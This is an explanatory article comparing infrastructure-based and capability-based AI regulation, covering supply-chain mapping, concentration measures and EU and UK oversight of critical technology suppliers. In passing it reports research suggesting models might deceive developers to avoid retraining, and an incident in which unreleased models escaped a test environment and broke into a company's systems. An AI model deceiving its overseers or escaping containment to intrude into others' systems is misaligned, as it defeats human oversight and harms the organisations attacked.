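# Infrastructure-based and capability-based approaches to regulating AI

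## What infrastructure-based and capability-based regulation each target

Infrastructure-based regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) targets the physical, digital and organisational dependencies of AI systems, such as chips, data centres and cloud services. Capability-based regulation determines which systems are covered, or what duties apply, by what a system can do, such as find flaws in software or help someone make a pathogen. Neither term has a settled meaning in law, and many rules mix the two approaches.

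A regulator has reason to worry about AI-assisted cyberattacks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, describes a competition in which an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and notes that criminal groups already use general-purpose AI in their operations. The regulator could take an infrastructure-based approach and ask who supplies the computing power behind such attacks, and which shared software is so widely used that one flaw would expose many organisations. Or it could take a capability-based approach and ask which models can find and exploit flaws, and how reliably.

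Regulators who ask about suppliers get an inventory of companies, customers and software components, while those who ask about models get test results. An inventory of the largest computing customers may leave out a small, efficient model that runs on ordinary hardware. Test results would not have warned of the Iranian drone attacks on Amazon-owned data centres that CyberScoop reports, which disrupted internet services without the use of a highly capable model.

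### What an AI system depends on

A dependency is an input, service or organisation needed to build or run an AI system. Dependencies can be physical, digital or organisational.

The physical infrastructure for AI begins with minerals. Sabbah and Uziel (2026), in *Understanding Global AI Governance Through a Three-Layer Framework*, list silicon for chips, gallium compounds for electronics that waste less energy, and rare earths such as dysprosium for the magnets in data-centre cooling systems. Many of these minerals come from China or countries aligned with it. The infrastructure also includes the chips themselves, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which carry out many calculations at once, as well as the data centres that house them, the cables that connect them and the power that runs them. Large technology companies now secure some of that power directly. Microsoft announced a nuclear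 energy deal for its data centres in 2024, and Meta followed in January 2026.

A dependency is a chokepoint when it has so few suppliers that controlling or losing one affects most users. The standard example is the Dutch company ASML. It is the only supplier of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that leading factories use to make advanced chips (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026, *Mapping AI Policy*).

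Digital dependencies include training data and cloud services, through which most developers rent computing from Amazon, Microsoft or Google. They also include software libraries for building and training neural networks, such as PyTorch and TensorFlow, and base models, which one company trains and others adapt. Another dependency is the access interface, such as an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to a model that stays on the supplier's machines.

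The organisational group, which is easier to overlook, covers the developers that train models, the firms that sell them inputs, and the data workers who clean and label training examples, often through crowdsourcing platforms or specialist labelling companies. Developers also depend on outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR or the UK's AI Security Institute, once a law or a company's own policy makes a release conditional on their tests.

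Other writers divide the same material differently. Sabbah and Uziel borrow three layers from internet governance: infrastructure, a "logical" layer of models and software, and a social layer of applications and their users. In *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) sort by data, compute (the computing power that trains or runs a model), models and algorithms, and deployment. Curl and Rozenshtein use seven stages, from chip designers to end users. They sort by role because one company can fill several roles. Google, for example, rents out cloud computing, supplies data through YouTube, develops models and sells applications built on them. The same overlap appears in supply-chain maps, which trace who depends on whom.

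Base models are hard to place in any of these lists. A company whose customer-service chatbot runs on another firm's model depends on that model much as it depends on electricity, and the chatbot stops if the supplier withdraws the model. But the model also has the capabilities that capability-based rules target. A rule about base models may therefore concern infrastructure, capability or both, depending on its wording.

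### How developers make and run a model

Today's leading models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. These strengths are called weights, and training sets them. The *International AI Safety Report* estimates that building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Developers do this in stages.

In pretraining, the developer trains the network on an enormous body of text, images or audio. A language model learns, roughly, to predict the next fragment of text. When a prediction is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the error, and it repeats this over billions or trillions of examples. The process takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but is not yet adapted to a particular job.

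Developers then refine the base model. They may train it further on examples from one field, such as X-ray images. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and a scoring method rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The score can be based on human preferences or on an automatic check of whether code works or a mathematical answer is correct.

Inference is the running of a trained model to produce answers or actions, such as when someone asks a chatbot a question. It needs chips too. Developers can get better answers by using more computing during inference. A "reasoning" system, for example, writes out intermediate steps before its final answer. Developers also surround models with scaffolding, which is software that supplies memory, a web browser and other tools. A model with such tools can work as an agent, pursuing a goal over many steps with little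 supervision.

The stages depend on different things, so regulation affects them differently. Restrictions on chips or training data affect pretraining most, while labour costs and rules on cross-border contracting matter more for data labelling. Capability can rise at any stage, including after the developer has finished training and a regulator has recorded how much computing it took. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (2026) argues that rules centred on the trained model therefore become less effective as more of the progress comes from elsewhere.

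### Capability, tendency and use

A capability is something a model can do when someone makes a serious effort to get the model to do it. A tendency, which much of the literature calls a propensity, is how the model is inclined to behave across situations. A use is what a person or organisation does with the model.

A model's ability to break into a poorly defended server is an example of a capability. If the model regularly breaks into servers without permission when a programmer asks it to repair a bug, it also has a worrying tendency. A bank uses the capability when it runs the model against its own servers to find weaknesses, and so does a gang that runs it against a hospital.

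The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI separates models' capabilities from their propensities, or tendencies. According to a summary by the law firm BCLP, the capabilities of concern include offensive cyber skills and the ability to evade human oversight. The propensities include misalignment with human intent, unreliable performance, lawlessness and discriminatory bias.

Capabilities, tendencies and use also require different kinds of evidence. One well-documented success is enough to show that a model has a capability, but a failed attempt proves much less, since the testers may not have tried hard enough. To assess a tendency, testers need to observe how often a behaviour occurs under many conditions and then judge whether those conditions resemble real life. That judgement is often contested. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan,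 2025) cites preliminary experiments suggesting that models might deceive their developers to avoid having their goals trained away, and notes that researchers disagree about whether such results predict behaviour outside the laboratory. Evidence of use has to come from the companies that deploy a model and from their customers, who know far more about the circumstances than a chip supplier does.

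Few capabilities are harmful in every setting. The skill needed to write a phishing email can also be used to write ordinary marketing copy, and detailed knowledge of virology can help someone develop a vaccine or build a weapon. Curl and Rozenshtein therefore think that regulators can rarely identify a harm without context. They count the production of child sexual abuse material as one of the clear exceptions.

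The EU's AI Act prohibits AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Hyperdimensional's *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation* observed that any user could, in theory, point a phone camera at someone and ask GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model, to infer that person's emotions. The ban is worded in terms of purpose and use, so this ability alone probably doesn't make ChatGPT unlawful in European schools. But products that weren't built to infer emotions can now do so, which makes this kind of ban hard to apply by looking at the product.

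### Trigger, harm and lever

Anyone drafting a rule has to decide what brings a company or system under it (the trigger), what it is meant to prevent (the harm), and what the regulator will act on (the lever), such as a chip shipment, a safety plan or a security standard for data centres. Ball and Ramakrishnan stress the difference between a statute's trigger and its substance, and Curl and Rozenshtein ask which harm a law addresses and which actor it targets. Together, these distinctions show why so many rules are hard to classify as one type or the other, since a rule can be infrastructure-based in its lever and capability-based in its trigger, or the reverse.

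In The Regulatory Review's *Focusing AI Governance on Qualitative Capability Leaps*, Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, wants regulators to concentrate on new and dangerous abilities, especially in biology and cyberattack. The essay also proposes hardware-level controls on systems that demonstrate capabilities in sensitive domains, so a system's capabilities would determine when regulators control its infrastructure. Export controls on models work similarly when officials justify them by a model's offensive cyber skill, an idea that a Lawfare article considers and rejects.

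AI capabilities can also be a reason to protect AI as infrastructure. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wants the US president to designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector. The government could then name a lead agency, define which entities belong to the sector and develop security standards for them. ARI's case for AI's importance to national security begins with the reported cyber abilities of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model. However, the resulting duties would apply to organisations because they belong to the sector, regardless of what their models can do. The United States already has 16 such sectors, and CyberScoop reports that the designation affects how federal agencies divide their limited resources.

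The EU's AI Act combines the two approaches in one trigger. Drafters of the code of practice explained on artificialintelligenceact.eu that "systemic risk", the category that brings extra duties, is at its core about capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. But the Act presumes that a model belongs in the category once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP (arithmetic operations on numbers with a decimal point), a measure of computing that a company can check in advance.

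Four American examples, which Curl and Rozenshtein and Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss, divide up as follows.

| Rule or proposal | Trigger | Harm | Lever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls on AI chips | Infrastructure: an advanced chip going to a restricted buyer | Rival states gaining advanced AI capability | Infrastructure: chip sales |
| Commerce Department reporting proposal, 2024 | Frontier AI development, including work on rented computing | Unsafe or poorly secured AI projects | Both: reports on cybersecurity and on adversarial tests of models |
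| California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Infrastructure as a stand-in for capability: more than 10^26 operations in training, with a cost test added later | Mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage | Developers' safety plans and a duty of reasonable care |
| Texas's HB 1709, under consideration until March 2025 | Use: AI in decisions affecting access to jobs, loans and other services | Discrimination | Risk management plans and impact assessments |

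A rule can go wrong when what it regulates differs from what lawmakers are worried about. If they fear a capability but set the threshold by computing power, the rule will miss a dangerous model that needed little computing power to train. Restricting chips will constrain medical research and climate modelling as well as weapons development, because all three use the same chips. However, regulators can count chips and restrict their sale without knowing who will eventually use the model.

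### How rules on particular uses differ

The Texas bill, HB 1709, regulates how AI is used. A rule on hiring applies because an employer is using software to help choose among applicants, whether that software is a simple scoring program or a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time), and regardless of whose data centre it runs on. HB 1709 defined AI broadly enough to cover both kinds of software. Illinois has enacted a law against discriminatory AI in hiring.

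Use-based rules have the advantage of applying close to the harm, where the people involved know what the system is for, but Ball and Ramakrishnan think such rules can become very burdensome. They argue that under HB 1709, a small business that advertised a job on social media might have needed an algorithmic impact assessment, because the platform's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. They concede that courts could have read the bill more narrowly. Their other objection seems harder to answer. If a model develops a tendency to deceive during training, the employer who later uses it has little chance of detecting the problem and no way to fix it.

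The EU found a purely use-based design too limited while drafting the AI Act. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* recounts that the draft at first covered only AI systems with a specific intended purpose, and that legislators added a section on models after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer another approach, in which the rules apply based on characteristics of the developing company, such as its annual research spending.

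### Who uses the labels, and who favours which approach

Writers use "infrastructure" and "capability" loosely and often pair them with other terms, so "capability-based" may not mean the same thing in a law firm's briefing as in an academic paper. The law firm Baker Botts' *Two Paths to AI Regulation* contrasts capability with use case rather than with infrastructure. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (Herrera, 2026) contrasts governing AI as a tool with governing it as infrastructure, and treats capability as something that infrastructure makes possible. Other writers usually refer to model-based, use-based and entity-based regulation.

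At least three groups support infrastructure-based rules. Computing power researchers value chokepoints because a government can control them even when it cannot reach foreign or anonymous users. Scholars of political economy, including Herrera, worry about concentration, lock-in and dependence on a few suppliers, which tests of individual systems do not measure. Policy analysts concerned with national resilience, such as those at the Atlantic Council, want governments to see clearly where dependence exists across the AI supply chain.

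Capability-based rules appeal most to people who worry mainly about severe misuse or loss of control. National-security writers like Frazier also value that a focus on new biological and cyber abilities leaves what an essay in The Regulatory Review calls "boring AI", such as scheduling tools and business analytics, to existing law. Researchers and officials who test frontier models favour the approach because they want safeguards to tighten when a model proves capable of something dangerous, however much computing its developer used.

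## How the dependencies of AI systems are mapped

A government that wants to regulate what AI depends on first has to find out who depends on whom. Since 2025, researchers have published several maps of these dependencies, some covering a single product and others much of the industry. There is no standard procedure, but the steps are usually the same. Researchers choose a system, list its inputs layer by layer, and draw the suppliers and the links between them. They then ask how fast users could replace each supplier, and look for chokepoints and failures that would spread.

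### From a product to a graph of its suppliers

*AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) describes an app that transcribes and summarises visits to the doctor. One organisation trains a large language model. The app's developer then fine-tunes that model, or trains it further on specialised data, using data from two unrelated hospitals. This involves four organisations, not counting the cloud provider, the chip designer or the people who labelled the original training data.

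Anyone mapping an AI system's dependencies has to decide how far to follow them. A map that starts from an app covers one product's suppliers, while a map that starts from the base model is much larger because it includes every product that uses the model. Tracing suppliers back to raw materials can also make the list very long. *The politics of artificial intelligence supply chains* (Muldoon, Valdivia and Badger, 2025) cites a company report in which Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, traced its tantalum, tin and gold to 259 companies, each of which has its own suppliers.

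Most large maps are graphs, which are sets of points (nodes) joined by lines or arrows (edges). For Hopkins and colleagues, a node is a model or a dataset, and an arrow runs from one node to another if a developer used the first to make the second. A component's ancestors are everything that went into it, however far back, and its descendants are everything that developers later made from it. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses organisations as nodes instead, with arrows running from supplier to customer and in both directions between partners. A graph of components is better for finding which products inherit a flaw in a dataset, while a graph of organisations is better for finding who could raise prices or cut off customers.

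People who map AI supply chains usually can't identify a system's components from the finished product. Hopkins and colleagues compare a modular supply chain to Lego bricks, which keep their shape and colour when joined, and an AI supply chain to a blended soup. Once a developer has fine-tuned a model on hospital data, for example, it is hard to tell which behaviour came from the base model and which from that data. The map therefore has to come from records such as contracts, company filings and press reports.

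Drawing the links doesn't show which of them matter most. Herrera suggests that something has become infrastructure when others organise their work around it, when access to it determines who can take part, and when they can't replace it without serious disruption. These criteria can be applied to each node, but they don't include a unit of measurement. The most useful measure is probably the time needed to replace the node. The OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure* reports that the most advanced chip factories take years to build. It also notes that Nikon and Canon, the other two large makers of lithography machines, have not got extreme ultraviolet technology to work, so nobody can currently replace ASML.

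Software can make a supplier hard to leave even when a rival product exists. Nvidia's customers program its chips through CUDA, Nvidia's own software environment, which has in effect become the industry standard. OpenAI developed an open-source alternative, Triton, and Muldoon and colleagues report that Meta, Microsoft and Google have backed it because they too want to depend less on Nvidia. Vendors of finished AI services seem easier to replace. In a survey for *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), a report by the British company Plexal and Oxford University's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre, 28% of respondents said their organisation had changed vendors over trust or compliance problems. The survey covered only 18 people from 13 organisations, so the percentage is a rough indication at best.

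To see how a failure would spread, the mapper follows the arrows downstream. Suppose the supplier of the base model in the medical app releases an update, and the app starts leaving drug names out of its summaries. The app's developer can retrain its own part, but this may not be enough. Hopkins and colleagues call this situation dispersed control. They define a component as subject to it when someone can change an ancestor within a given number of steps, and no change to the component itself would restore the old behaviour. The developer then has to either persuade the supplier to reverse the update or find another supplier.

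Some failures come through dependencies that a short list would miss. Plexal and the Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre recount that in December 2022 attackers uploaded a malicious package called "torchtriton" to a public repository of Python software. The package imitated a real component of the PyTorch library and stole data from users' machines. A company whose map listed PyTorch, but not the packages PyTorch uses, would have had no reason to check for the malicious package.

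### Layer schemes and what they leave out

People who map dependencies use a list of layers to decide which inputs to look for, so they can easily miss an input that has no layer. Sabbah and Uziel's three-layer scheme adapts a division of the internet that the legal scholar Yochai Benkler proposed in 2000. Sabbah and Uziel concede that their scheme has several gaps. Minerals could form a layer below infrastructure, base models could have their own layer, and robots and self-driving cars could share another. Data doesn't fit in any single layer, because it comes from people's activity, is stored in data centres and shapes models.

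The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, divides the AI supply chain into five layers. BIS (2025) lists them as hardware, cloud infrastructure, training data, foundation models (or base models) and applications. A February 2026 bulletin by BIS researchers changed the list to computing power, infrastructure, data tools, models and applications, according to Central Banking's *US firms dominate entire AI supply chains*. Companies that sell data tools don't necessarily own training data, so comparing BIS figures from the two years requires checking what each layer contains.

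The OECD study covers physical infrastructure in more detail, from chip design to the power and cooling of data centres. Its diagrams omit data, algorithms, models and know-how. Muldoon and colleagues use four "spheres" and, unusually, follow the hardware until it is discarded. Plexal and the Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre, which focus on security, separate a model's deployment from the interfaces that connect it to users and other software, because attackers can exploit the two differently.

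| Scheme | Layers | What has no layer of its own |
|---|---|---|
| Sabbah and Uziel | Infrastructure; logical; social | Minerals, base models, physical AI systems, data |
| BIS, 2025 | Hardware; cloud; training data; foundation models; applications | Minerals, energy, data workers |
| OECD | Chips; data centres and cloud; power, cooling and networks | Data, algorithms, models, know-how |
| Muldoon and colleagues | Infrastructure; preparation; deployment; e-waste | Investors |
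| Plexal and the Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre | Hardware; compute infrastructure; AI core (data, algorithm, model); deployment; integration and user interfaces | Minerals, investors |

Some gaps in these maps are harmless for some purposes. A competition authority studying chip prices can use a map that leaves out data workers. But a bank supervisor who relied on the OECD's diagrams would not notice that two banks used the same base model.

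### Measuring concentration layer by layer

The usual measure of concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). It is the sum of the squares of all suppliers' market shares, in per cent:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index adds up the squares of suppliers' percentage shares, which gives large suppliers more weight. A monopolist scores 100², or 10,000, and four equal suppliers score 4 × 25², or 2,500. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal suppliers that would produce the same score.

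Measured concentration depends on which layer of the supply chain is examined. Suppose three banks of equal size each buy a fraud-detection service from a different vendor. Each vendor has a third of the market, so the concentration index is 3 × 33.3², or 3,333, the lowest possible for three suppliers. Two of the vendors run their services on the same base model. Measured by model, one supplier has two thirds of the market and another has one third, so the index is 66.7² + 33.3², or 5,556. All three vendors rent their computing from the same cloud company, so the index at that layer is 10,000.

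If one vendor fails, one bank loses its service. If the shared model fails, two banks lose theirs, and if the cloud fails, all three do. A supervisor who looked only at the banks' own contracts would see three vendors with equal shares but not their common dependency. A bank that split its business between two vendors to spread the risk would still lose both services if the cloud failed.

The index depends on which companies are counted as a single supplier. If the same parent company owned two of the vendors, the score at the top layer would also be 5,556. The index also doesn't measure how easily a supplier can be replaced. A cloud score of 10,000 is much less worrying if the vendors can move to another cloud in an afternoon than if the move takes a year.

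Published market shares are often incomplete, but even one large share sets a minimum for the index, since the squares of the other shares can only add to it. The minimums in the table are based on estimates from the OECD and, for cloud computing, from Muldoon and colleagues.

| Market | Share of the leading suppliers | Lowest possible HHI |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs for AI | Nvidia, over 80% | 6,400 |
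| AI accelerator chips in China, 2025 | Nvidia 54%, Huawei 28% | 3,700 |
| Manufacture of the most advanced chips | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 |
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines | ASML, 100% | 10,000 |
| Cloud computing | Amazon, Microsoft and Google, two thirds together | About 1,480 |

The management of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, said in 2024 that 99% of the world's AI accelerators used its technology. The cloud estimate is also from 2024, and its minimum assumes that the three companies have equal shares. The OECD found high concentration in less visible parts of the chip industry too. Cadence, Synopsys and Arm together have more than 60% of the market for chip-design software, and SK Hynix reportedly has over half of the market for the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.

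BIS economists Gambacorta and Shreeti (2025) attribute the structure of these markets to high fixed costs, economies of scale, network effects and rapid technological progress. The strength of these forces varies by market. Cloud computing looks far less concentrated than chipmaking on these numbers, although moving a large system between clouds may still be difficult.

### What the maps have found

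Muldoon and colleagues traced ChatGPT's supply chain from mines to discarded hardware. They chose ChatGPT partly because OpenAI had more public material written about it than its competitors did. Microsoft put Nvidia's chips into a supercomputer in Iowa, on which OpenAI trained GPT-4. Sama, a data-labelling company, paid Kenyan workers less than $2 an hour to label harmful content so that the model would produce less of it. The study also lists downstream products that rely on OpenAI's models, including a writing tool, a therapy chatbot and a financial advice service.

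The available detail varies a lot along the supply chain. OpenAI has said it uses PyTorch but hasn't published a full list of its software, so Muldoon and colleagues inferred some of the rest from standard industry practice. Starting with GPT-4, OpenAI also stopped disclosing its training data. The location of the training was secret until a Microsoft executive announced it. One company's supply chain also can't represent the whole industry. Muldoon and colleagues expect that a map of a Chinese company would look very different, with data labelling done inside the country and different key suppliers.

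Domínguez Hernández, Perini and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a sociotechnical ecology of artificial intelligence*, trace the actors who make AI, how these actors depend on one another, and which arrangements existed long before the current models. Their method, "infrastructural inversion", comes from the social study of infrastructure and means studying a technology through the underlying systems that users normally ignore. They conclude that new AI systems are less unprecedented than they seem, because companies build them on existing infrastructure and market relations. In the ChatGPT study, for example, Microsoft's data centres already existed when the company became partners with OpenAI in 2019.

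From this, Domínguez Hernández and colleagues derive four aims for governance: decentralised AI infrastructure; environmental and "epistemic" justice (fair treatment of different kinds of knowledge); cross-border rules on data and data work; and more international coordination and participation. These aims depend on the researchers' values as well as on the map. Other researchers see an advantage in the same concentration. Muldoon and colleagues, for instance, think that bottlenecks give regulators and protest movements places to intervene, and governments already use the bottleneck in chips for export controls. Decentralising the infrastructure would make the system less dependent on a few companies, but it would also remove some of these places to intervene.

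Cen and colleagues made the largest of these maps. They started with 36 developers and suppliers of models, such as OpenAI, Alibaba and Mistral AI, and searched Google for news of their partnerships, deals and investments in each month since November 2022. They then used a language model to extract every relationship between two organisations, with its type, direction and date, from the more than 13,000 documents they found. The result covers about 9,700 actors. After dropping those that appeared fewer than three times, they analysed 4,520 actors and 37,472 links.

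Who seems most important in this graph depends on how one measures importance.

| Measure | What it captures | Highest-ranked actor |
|---|---|---|
| Degree | Number of links | Google (1,345) |
| Betweenness | How often an actor lies on the shortest route between two others | Google |
| PageRank | Links with actors that are themselves well connected | OpenAI |
| Two-step descendants | Organisations within two steps downstream | Nvidia (1,817) |
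| SpringRank | How far upstream an actor is, here among links in which one supplies another | TSMC |
| Cross-community degree | Neighbours in other clusters of the graph | Google (574) |

Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic have the most links and also connect the most clusters. In the computing hardware part of the graph, Nvidia has 165 neighbours in other clusters, and AMD is second with 48. ASML, the standard example of a chokepoint, appears in none of these rankings. It sells to only a few customers, so it has few links. The search also started from model companies, and its coverage gets thinner further upstream. The dataset doesn't record how hard a supplier would be to replace, so a regulator who relied on link counts would miss ASML.

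Cen and colleagues also calculated the concentration index, using each company's share of relationships instead of its share of sales. On the 10,000-point scale, computing hardware scores 540, models 360 and data 260. About 18 companies with equal shares would produce the hardware score, which is high for a group of 740. The score is far below the minimum of 6,400 for AI GPUs because the group includes many more kinds of company than GPU designers, and because a contract worth billions counts the same as a small one. Cen and colleagues expect that an index based on revenue would be higher, so their ranking of the layers is more useful than the scores.

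They also conclude that concentration is rising, but the evidence for this is mixed. Two measures of inequality among the companies rose after 2023. The number of equal companies that would give the same index also rose, which suggests that concentration fell. Both can be true if many small companies have joined the network while the group of large ones has grown.

The graph makes it easier to see circular relationships that are hard to spot in any single document. For example, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. G42 was a founding partner of the investment firm MGX, MGX invested in OpenAI, and OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft. A list of layers would put these companies in separate rows. The graph suggests that financial trouble at one could spread to the others through investments as well as the supply of computing.

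### Where mapping fails, and how mappers respond

Many of the most important contracts are secret. In *AI Supply Chains*, a talk that shares its short title with the earlier paper, Cen (2025) said that confidentiality clauses hide many of the relationships, and that companies may describe the same deal differently in a press release and in a filing to the US financial regulator. Her team deliberately uses public sources because, she argues, knowing what outsiders can't find may help lawmakers decide which disclosures to require. That seems a reasonable use of an incomplete map, but the gaps remain, and a missing link may mean either that no contract exists or that one exists but hasn't been announced.

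The links that do appear seem fairly reliable. Cen and colleagues checked 50 random relationships against the original pages and fully confirmed 45. Four pages could no longer be checked, and in the remaining case the dataset listed an established relationship as only proposed. However, about 80% of the relationships in a given month appear in just one document, so they can't be compared across sources. Even widely covered relationships can be reported inconsistently. In February 2026, some reports described a plan by Nvidia to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, while others described a coming deal of about $20 billion.

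Indirect suppliers are a problem mainly for companies that try to map their own dependencies. A company knows its suppliers, and perhaps their suppliers, but rarely anyone further up the chain. Hopkins and colleagues call the connections beyond that point hidden interactions. For example, one of the medical app's hospital datasets might overlap with the data behind the base model. The app could then be overconfident about cases that appear in both, and its developer wouldn't know to check. In the survey by Plexal and the Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre, 78% of respondents said their organisation had only limited or partial visibility of its AI supply chain.

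That report also identifies 11 "grey zones" where it is unclear who has control or responsibility. They include models that companies rent through an API, outsourced data labelling, and "shadow IT", meaning AI tools that employees use without approval and that won't appear in any supplier contract. The report proposes assessing the risks continuously and adopting a common vocabulary, so that companies and governments can at least describe their dependencies in the same terms.

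An outside researcher can sometimes trace dependencies further than the companies themselves can, by combining documents about many of them. Cen and colleagues' data, for example, record that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, got access to OpenAI's models through a licence with Microsoft. This kind of search can also miss dependencies. Cen and colleagues used English search terms and a San Francisco location, and they found most about companies close to the 36 they started from. They hope to add more starting points, and their software can search back to 2022 for each new one.

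Maps also age quickly. In Cen and colleagues' graph of who uses OpenAI's models, one link describes Microsoft as having exclusive access to OpenAI's technology, and another describes OpenAI as offering its models through Google Cloud. They can't both be current. The software records each relationship as it stood when the source document appeared, and the link stays in the data after the arrangement changes. To address this, Cen and colleagues run the search regularly and date every link so that users can filter out old ones. Sabbah and Uziel put their much simpler map in a public repository and invited readers to correct it. The ChatGPT study has no such mechanism, and parts of it describe arrangements from 2023.

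Better data would help with all of these problems, but not with misuse or with a model that acts in ways its developer didn't intend. Even a complete list of a model's suppliers and customers doesn't show whether the model can write working malware. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. The incident category in Cen and colleagues' dataset includes 35 documents about this break-in, all published after it happened. Such records can help investigators work out which organisations were involved and who was responsible, but someone would have had to test the models to learn beforehand that they were capable of it.

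## Oversight of suppliers on which many AI users depend

Researchers who map AI supply chains have to do so without seeing secret contracts, but a financial regulator can order banks to disclose theirs. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU law that has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to keep registers of their technology suppliers. Authorities use the registers to find suppliers that many firms share, and then oversee the most important ones directly. DORA covers cloud companies that run much of the world's AI, although it isn't an AI law, and it may cover AI developers next.

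### From a register to an inspection

DORA applies to many kinds of financial firm, including banks, insurers and crypto-asset companies. RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?* explains that a supplier is any outside company that sells these firms information and communications technology (ICT) services, such as cloud computing, software, data analytics or networks. Most of these suppliers never deal with an EU overseer. They do so only if the three European Supervisory Authorities (for banking, for insurance and pensions, and for securities markets) jointly designate them as critical.

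ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) describes the designation procedure. The authorities first collect the registers of each firm's contracts for ICT services. Together with national supervisors, they then assess how important a provider is to the financial system, whether it supports critical functions, and how easily its customers could replace it. They notify any provider they consider critical, and it can respond with a reasoned statement before they decide.

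Suppose 300 banks buy a staff-training tool from one company, while 15 large banks process card payments on another company's servers. The payments company is much more likely to be critical under DORA, despite having fewer customers, because its failure would stop an essential service that the banks couldn't quickly move elsewhere. The concentration index uses only market shares, so it doesn't measure how essential a service is or how quickly customers could move it.

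Each designated provider gets a lead overseer from one of the three authorities. According to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026), the lead overseer can request information, investigate, inspect and issue recommendations, and DORA allows financial penalties in some circumstances. The overseer assesses whether the provider manages its risks well enough to keep its services to financial firms running.

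The overseers have few staff for this. PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* reports about 30 supervisors from 2026, or fewer than two for each of the 19 designated providers, some of which are among the world's largest companies. The overseers probably rely heavily on what the providers tell them. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports that regulators' control over cloud providers could still be limited, even though the list includes some of their EU subsidiaries.

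Banks remain responsible for risks from their suppliers. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) explain in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* why this may not be enough when the supplier provides AI. A bank may not know about a risk because the supplier keeps it confidential or hasn't noticed it. Some risks also appear only when components from several companies interact. Reed and colleagues would keep the bank primarily responsible but also hold suppliers accountable for what they know and control. Microsoft funded the research, although this conclusion would give companies like Microsoft more duties.

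### The UK regime, and who is on each list

The UK has a separate regime for "critical third parties", suppliers whose failure could disrupt many financial firms at once. The Treasury decides which companies it covers. HM Treasury (2024) explains that the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority can then set and enforce rules for these companies, gather information and investigate. An EU lead overseer, by contrast, issues recommendations rather than binding rules.

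The UK rules took effect on 1 January 2025, but they bind a company only after it is designated, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* (2026). The Treasury made its first designations in July 2026, so the rules applied to nobody for 18 months. The EU authorities collected firms' registers before choosing providers. British firms will start reporting more detailed information about their suppliers only in 2027, according to Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system*. The Treasury did gather other evidence before it made its designations, but it may have had less complete information than the EU authorities about which suppliers firms use.

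| | EU, under DORA | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Who designates | The three European Supervisory Authorities | The Treasury, after consulting regulators and suppliers |
| Who oversees | A lead overseer from one of the three authorities | Three financial regulators jointly |
| First designations | November 2025 | July 2026 |
| Companies by early December 2026 | 19 | 9 |
| Specialist AI developers | None | None |

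The EU and UK lists both include Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. The EU's also includes data-centre and network companies and suppliers of specialist financial technology, according to Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025). In November 2026, the UK added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). British oversight covers only the systemic services that designated companies provide to the financial sector. Google, for example, develops AI models, but the regulators could presumably examine one only as part of such a service.

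OpenAI and Anthropic are on neither list. At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, officials indicated that specialist AI developers would probably meet DORA's criteria in future. Marc Andries, DORA's joint oversight director, said that AI companies had expressed interest in joining, though Business Quarter reports no timetable. DORA allows a provider to apply for designation, and a developer might do so to reassure the banks that buy from it.

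In January 2026, the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee also called for the government to designate major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year. After the first four designations, the committee said the government might need to consider specific AI firms as their use in finance grows, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026). The designations added in November did not include any such firms.

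Registers of direct contracts may understate how much banks depend on a model developer, because a bank often gets the model through another software supplier, as in the earlier fraud-detection example.

### Evidence from outages and incident reports

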